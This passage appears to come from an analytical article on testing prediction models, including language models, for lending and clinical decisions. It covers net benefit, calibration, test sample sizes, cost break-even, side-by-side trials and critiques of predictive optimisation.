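$$\text{NB}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a lender, TP is the number of refused applicants who would have defaulted, FP is the number of refused applicants who would have repaid, and n is the number of applicants. At a 10% threshold, each false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive, which fits a loan that earns 100 if repaid and loses 900 if the borrower defaults.

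The gain from using a model can be modest even when its AUC is high, as with the ovarian tumour model ADNEX (AUC 0.91). Van Calster and colleagues report that, at a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, out of 894. Its net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for performing the advanced operation on everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing 13 women in 100 an unnecessary advanced operation without missing any tumour.

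Now take two invented models and 10,000 loan applicants, 1,000 of whom would default. Each model sorts the applicants into three groups.

| Group | Applicants | Language model: score | Language model: actual default rate | Regression: score | Regression: actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 1,000 | 20% | 40% | 28% | 28% |
| Middle | 3,000 | 5% | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| Lowest scores | 6,000 | 1% | 2.5% | 4% | 4% |

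The language model ranks applicants better than the regression, but its scores are far too low. The regression is perfectly calibrated. Approving everyone and refusing everyone both have a net benefit of zero here and earn the lender nothing.

| | AUC | F1 | Refused, would default | Refused, would repay | Net benefit | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, raw | 0.79 | 0.40 | 400 | 600 | 0.033 | 30 |
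| Regression | 0.72 | 0.30 | 760 | 3,240 | 0.040 | 36 |
| Language model, recalibrated | 0.79 | 0.34 | 850 | 3,150 | 0.050 | 45 |

A lender that compared AUCs and installed the raw language model would earn 60,000 less than with the regression. One that compared net benefit but skipped recalibration would keep the regression and miss out on 90,000.

The least profitable option has the highest F1 score. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 measures and found that only F1 both can be higher for wrong probabilities than for correct ones and mixes statistical quality with the consequences of errors. When they recalibrated ADNEX, every strictly proper measure improved and F1 got worse. Husain and Saha tune thresholds to maximise F1, but they caution against doing so without minimum requirements.

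Net benefit assumes that every case has the same stakes. If loans differ in size, the lender should add up the actual profit under each model's decisions. Sharma and colleagues found that acting on Jev's probabilities cost more than acting on its top answers, so if a model gives both, it is worth calculating the cost of acting on each.

### How many cases the test needs

To measure an event rate p to within a margin d at 95% confidence takes about

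$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

cases. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864 cases, of which about 86 have the outcome. A bank that wants the same precision for four regions needs 864 in each, or about 3,460. At a 4% default rate a margin of 2 points is too loose to be much use, and a margin of 1 point takes about 1,475 loans.

These figures cover a single rate. To check the scores near a 10% threshold, the lender needs 864 applicants in that range. If a fifth of applicants have such scores, it needs about 4,300 in all.

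A test on too few patients can make a well-calibrated model look badly calibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model, each on 100 patients. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% depending on the sample. *Predicting 6-month decisional regret among family surrogate decision-makers of ICU patients* (Gong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on about 100 held-out people and reported that logistic regression had the most stable calibration. Logistic regression may be the most stable, but a sample of about 100 can't establish that.

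A common rule of thumb is that drawing a calibration curve requires at least 200 cases with the outcome, which means 5,000 loans at a 4% default rate. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size for each model. For a model that predicts deterioration in covid-19 patients, 43% of whom deteriorate, measuring the AUC required 347 patients and measuring the calibration slope required 949, or 2,137 with a tighter margin of error.

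Comparing two models' decisions also takes many cases, because only those on which the models disagree help show which is better. Suppose they disagree on 2,250 of the 10,000 invented applicants, 250 who would default and 2,000 who would repay. The recalibrated language model's lead of 0.010 in net benefit then has a margin of error of about 0.003. With 1,000 applicants, the margin would be 0.010, as large as the lead. The 1,000 test loans in the earlier split would therefore be barely enough to detect a gain worth 90,000 on 10,000 applicants.

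### What the replacement has to earn

The fees in the table are for 100,000 decisions a year, each with 1,000 input tokens and, for the two general models, 500 output tokens.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Fees per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions API | $0.10 | free | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | $1,400 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $3,500 |

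The Gemini price is the full price. Willison (2026) reported a half-price offer that ended on 30 November. OpenAI charges half price for work that can wait for a batch run, and 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 宣布全面开放决策 API* that the Decisions API charges a tenth of the normal rate for repeated input.

Upkeep will usually cost far more than the fees. Somebody has to label cases, recalibrate, monitor the results and repeat the tests when the provider retires a version. If that takes 400 hours a year at $100 an hour, it costs $40,000. With a fine-tuned model, there is also a risk that the provider will withdraw it. OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, and existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires their base models.

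The replacement breaks even when its gain in net benefit reaches

$$\Delta\text{NB}=\frac{F+U}{N\times L}$$

where F is the fees, U the upkeep, N the number of decisions and L the loss from one missed case. With Gemini's fees and a loss of $900 per default, that is 41,400 / (100,000 × 900) = 0.00046, or one more default caught per 2,200 applications with no extra refusals. The recalibrated language model's lead of 0.010 would bring in $900,000 a year. But no affordable test can confirm a gain as small as 0.00046, so the lender should ask for one that its test can detect.

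A new model is less likely to pay for itself when each error costs little to correct. Suppose an office sorts 100,000 letters a year and correcting a misdirected letter costs $5. If the new model costs about 41 cents a letter, it has to prevent more than eight errors per 100 letters to cover its cost. If the present system misdirects only five in 100, even a perfect model would lose money unless it also saved staff time.

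Delay seldom enters the sum. It rules language models out of the fastest card-payment checks and hardly matters for loan applications.

### Running both models side by side

A good result on past cases justifies a trial in which both models score every new case but only the old model's score is used to make decisions. The trial exposes problems that don't appear in tidy archived data, such as missing fields, late documents and provider outages. Once outcomes are known, the organisation can compare the old model's decisions with those the new model would have made.

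A lender that tests a new model while the old one still makes the decisions can check only some of the cases where the two disagree. It eventually learns the outcome when the old model approves an applicant whom the new one would refuse, but not when the old model refuses an applicant whom the new one would approve, because no loan is made. The lender can fill this gap by approving a small random share of applicants just over the risk threshold. At an average risk of 12.5%, each such loan loses 25 on average, so 400 of them would cost about 10,000. Hospitals have a related problem. A patient who gets preventive treatment because of the old score may never develop the condition, which makes the new model's warning look like a false alarm.

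Once the new model is in use, the organisation can run some checks without waiting for outcomes. A shift in the average score or in the share of cases over the threshold may mean that the applicants have changed. To catch changes in the model, the organisation can rescore the same 200 old files every week. If the scores change by more than they usually vary between repeated requests, that suggests a change made by the provider or in the organisation's own software.

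Once outcomes are known, the simplest check is to divide the number of observed events by the sum of the predicted probabilities. ADNEX's ratio on new patients was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, despite its excellent AUC. Small deviations from 1 can be due to chance. If 2,000 loans each have a 5% risk of default, the lender should expect 100 defaults, but a count between about 81 and 119 could easily be due to chance.

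The same check matters when an organisation uses a model in a new place. Wang and colleagues describe the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that helps US courts decide whom to detain before trial. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so its risk thresholds lead to too many detentions. Keeping the old regression running takes almost no resources and lets the organisation switch back to it.

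### Decisions that perhaps should not use a prediction

The test so far assumes that the organisation should predict what will happen to each person. Wang and colleagues dispute that for decisions they call predictive optimisation, in which a program learns from data to predict a future event in someone's life and an organisation bases a decision about that person on the prediction. Their objection covers regressions as well as language models. They studied eight systems closely, including Upstart's loan scoring and a life insurance tool, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in every one.

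One flaw is that an accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court that sets higher bail for a defendant who seems likely to reoffend may make reoffending more likely. Another is that the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. Optum's ImpactPro predicted healthcare costs to find the patients with the greatest needs, but people with poor access to care cost less than their needs would suggest. A third is that people adapt, for example by opening shop cards they don't need to improve a credit score. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers have to show how theirs avoid these flaws.

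Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that some decisions need a forecast but no knowledge of causes. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) calls these prediction policy problems. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Defenders of prediction also criticise the alternatives. Johnson and Zhang argue that rules based on categories are crude and that officials seldom test whether they work.

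Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real decision as simple as the umbrella example. Lending comes fairly close when the only choice is whether to lend, since refusing an applicant certainly prevents a default. It is less similar when the lender sets the interest rate, because a higher rate makes repayment harder. Wang and colleagues also accept that the need for justification is greatest when a government imposes a burden that people cannot escape, such as detention, and smaller when a private firm offers something that others offer too, so an ordinary consumer loan needs less justification than a decision to investigate a family.

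An organisation can include the alternatives in its test. Wang and colleagues suggest simple categories, like the age groups that many US states used for scarce covid-19 vaccines, and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Choosing whole groups can also work better than choosing individuals. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a model by Shirali and colleagues in which targeting individuals works better only when inequality between groups is low and the budget is high. A city with little money for job training might therefore do better to fund its poorest districts.

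Net benefit can compare these rules only on how well they pick people. It assumes that acting on a true positive does a fixed amount of good, an assumption the bail example undermines. Testing this assumption requires an experiment, such as offering the training to a random half of those selected and comparing the two halves' outcomes.

Zero-shot language models make the objection more pressing, because they can produce a risk score for an outcome that nobody has recorded. An agency that buys such a score has no past cases to test it on, so it cannot provide the proof that Wang and colleagues would require.
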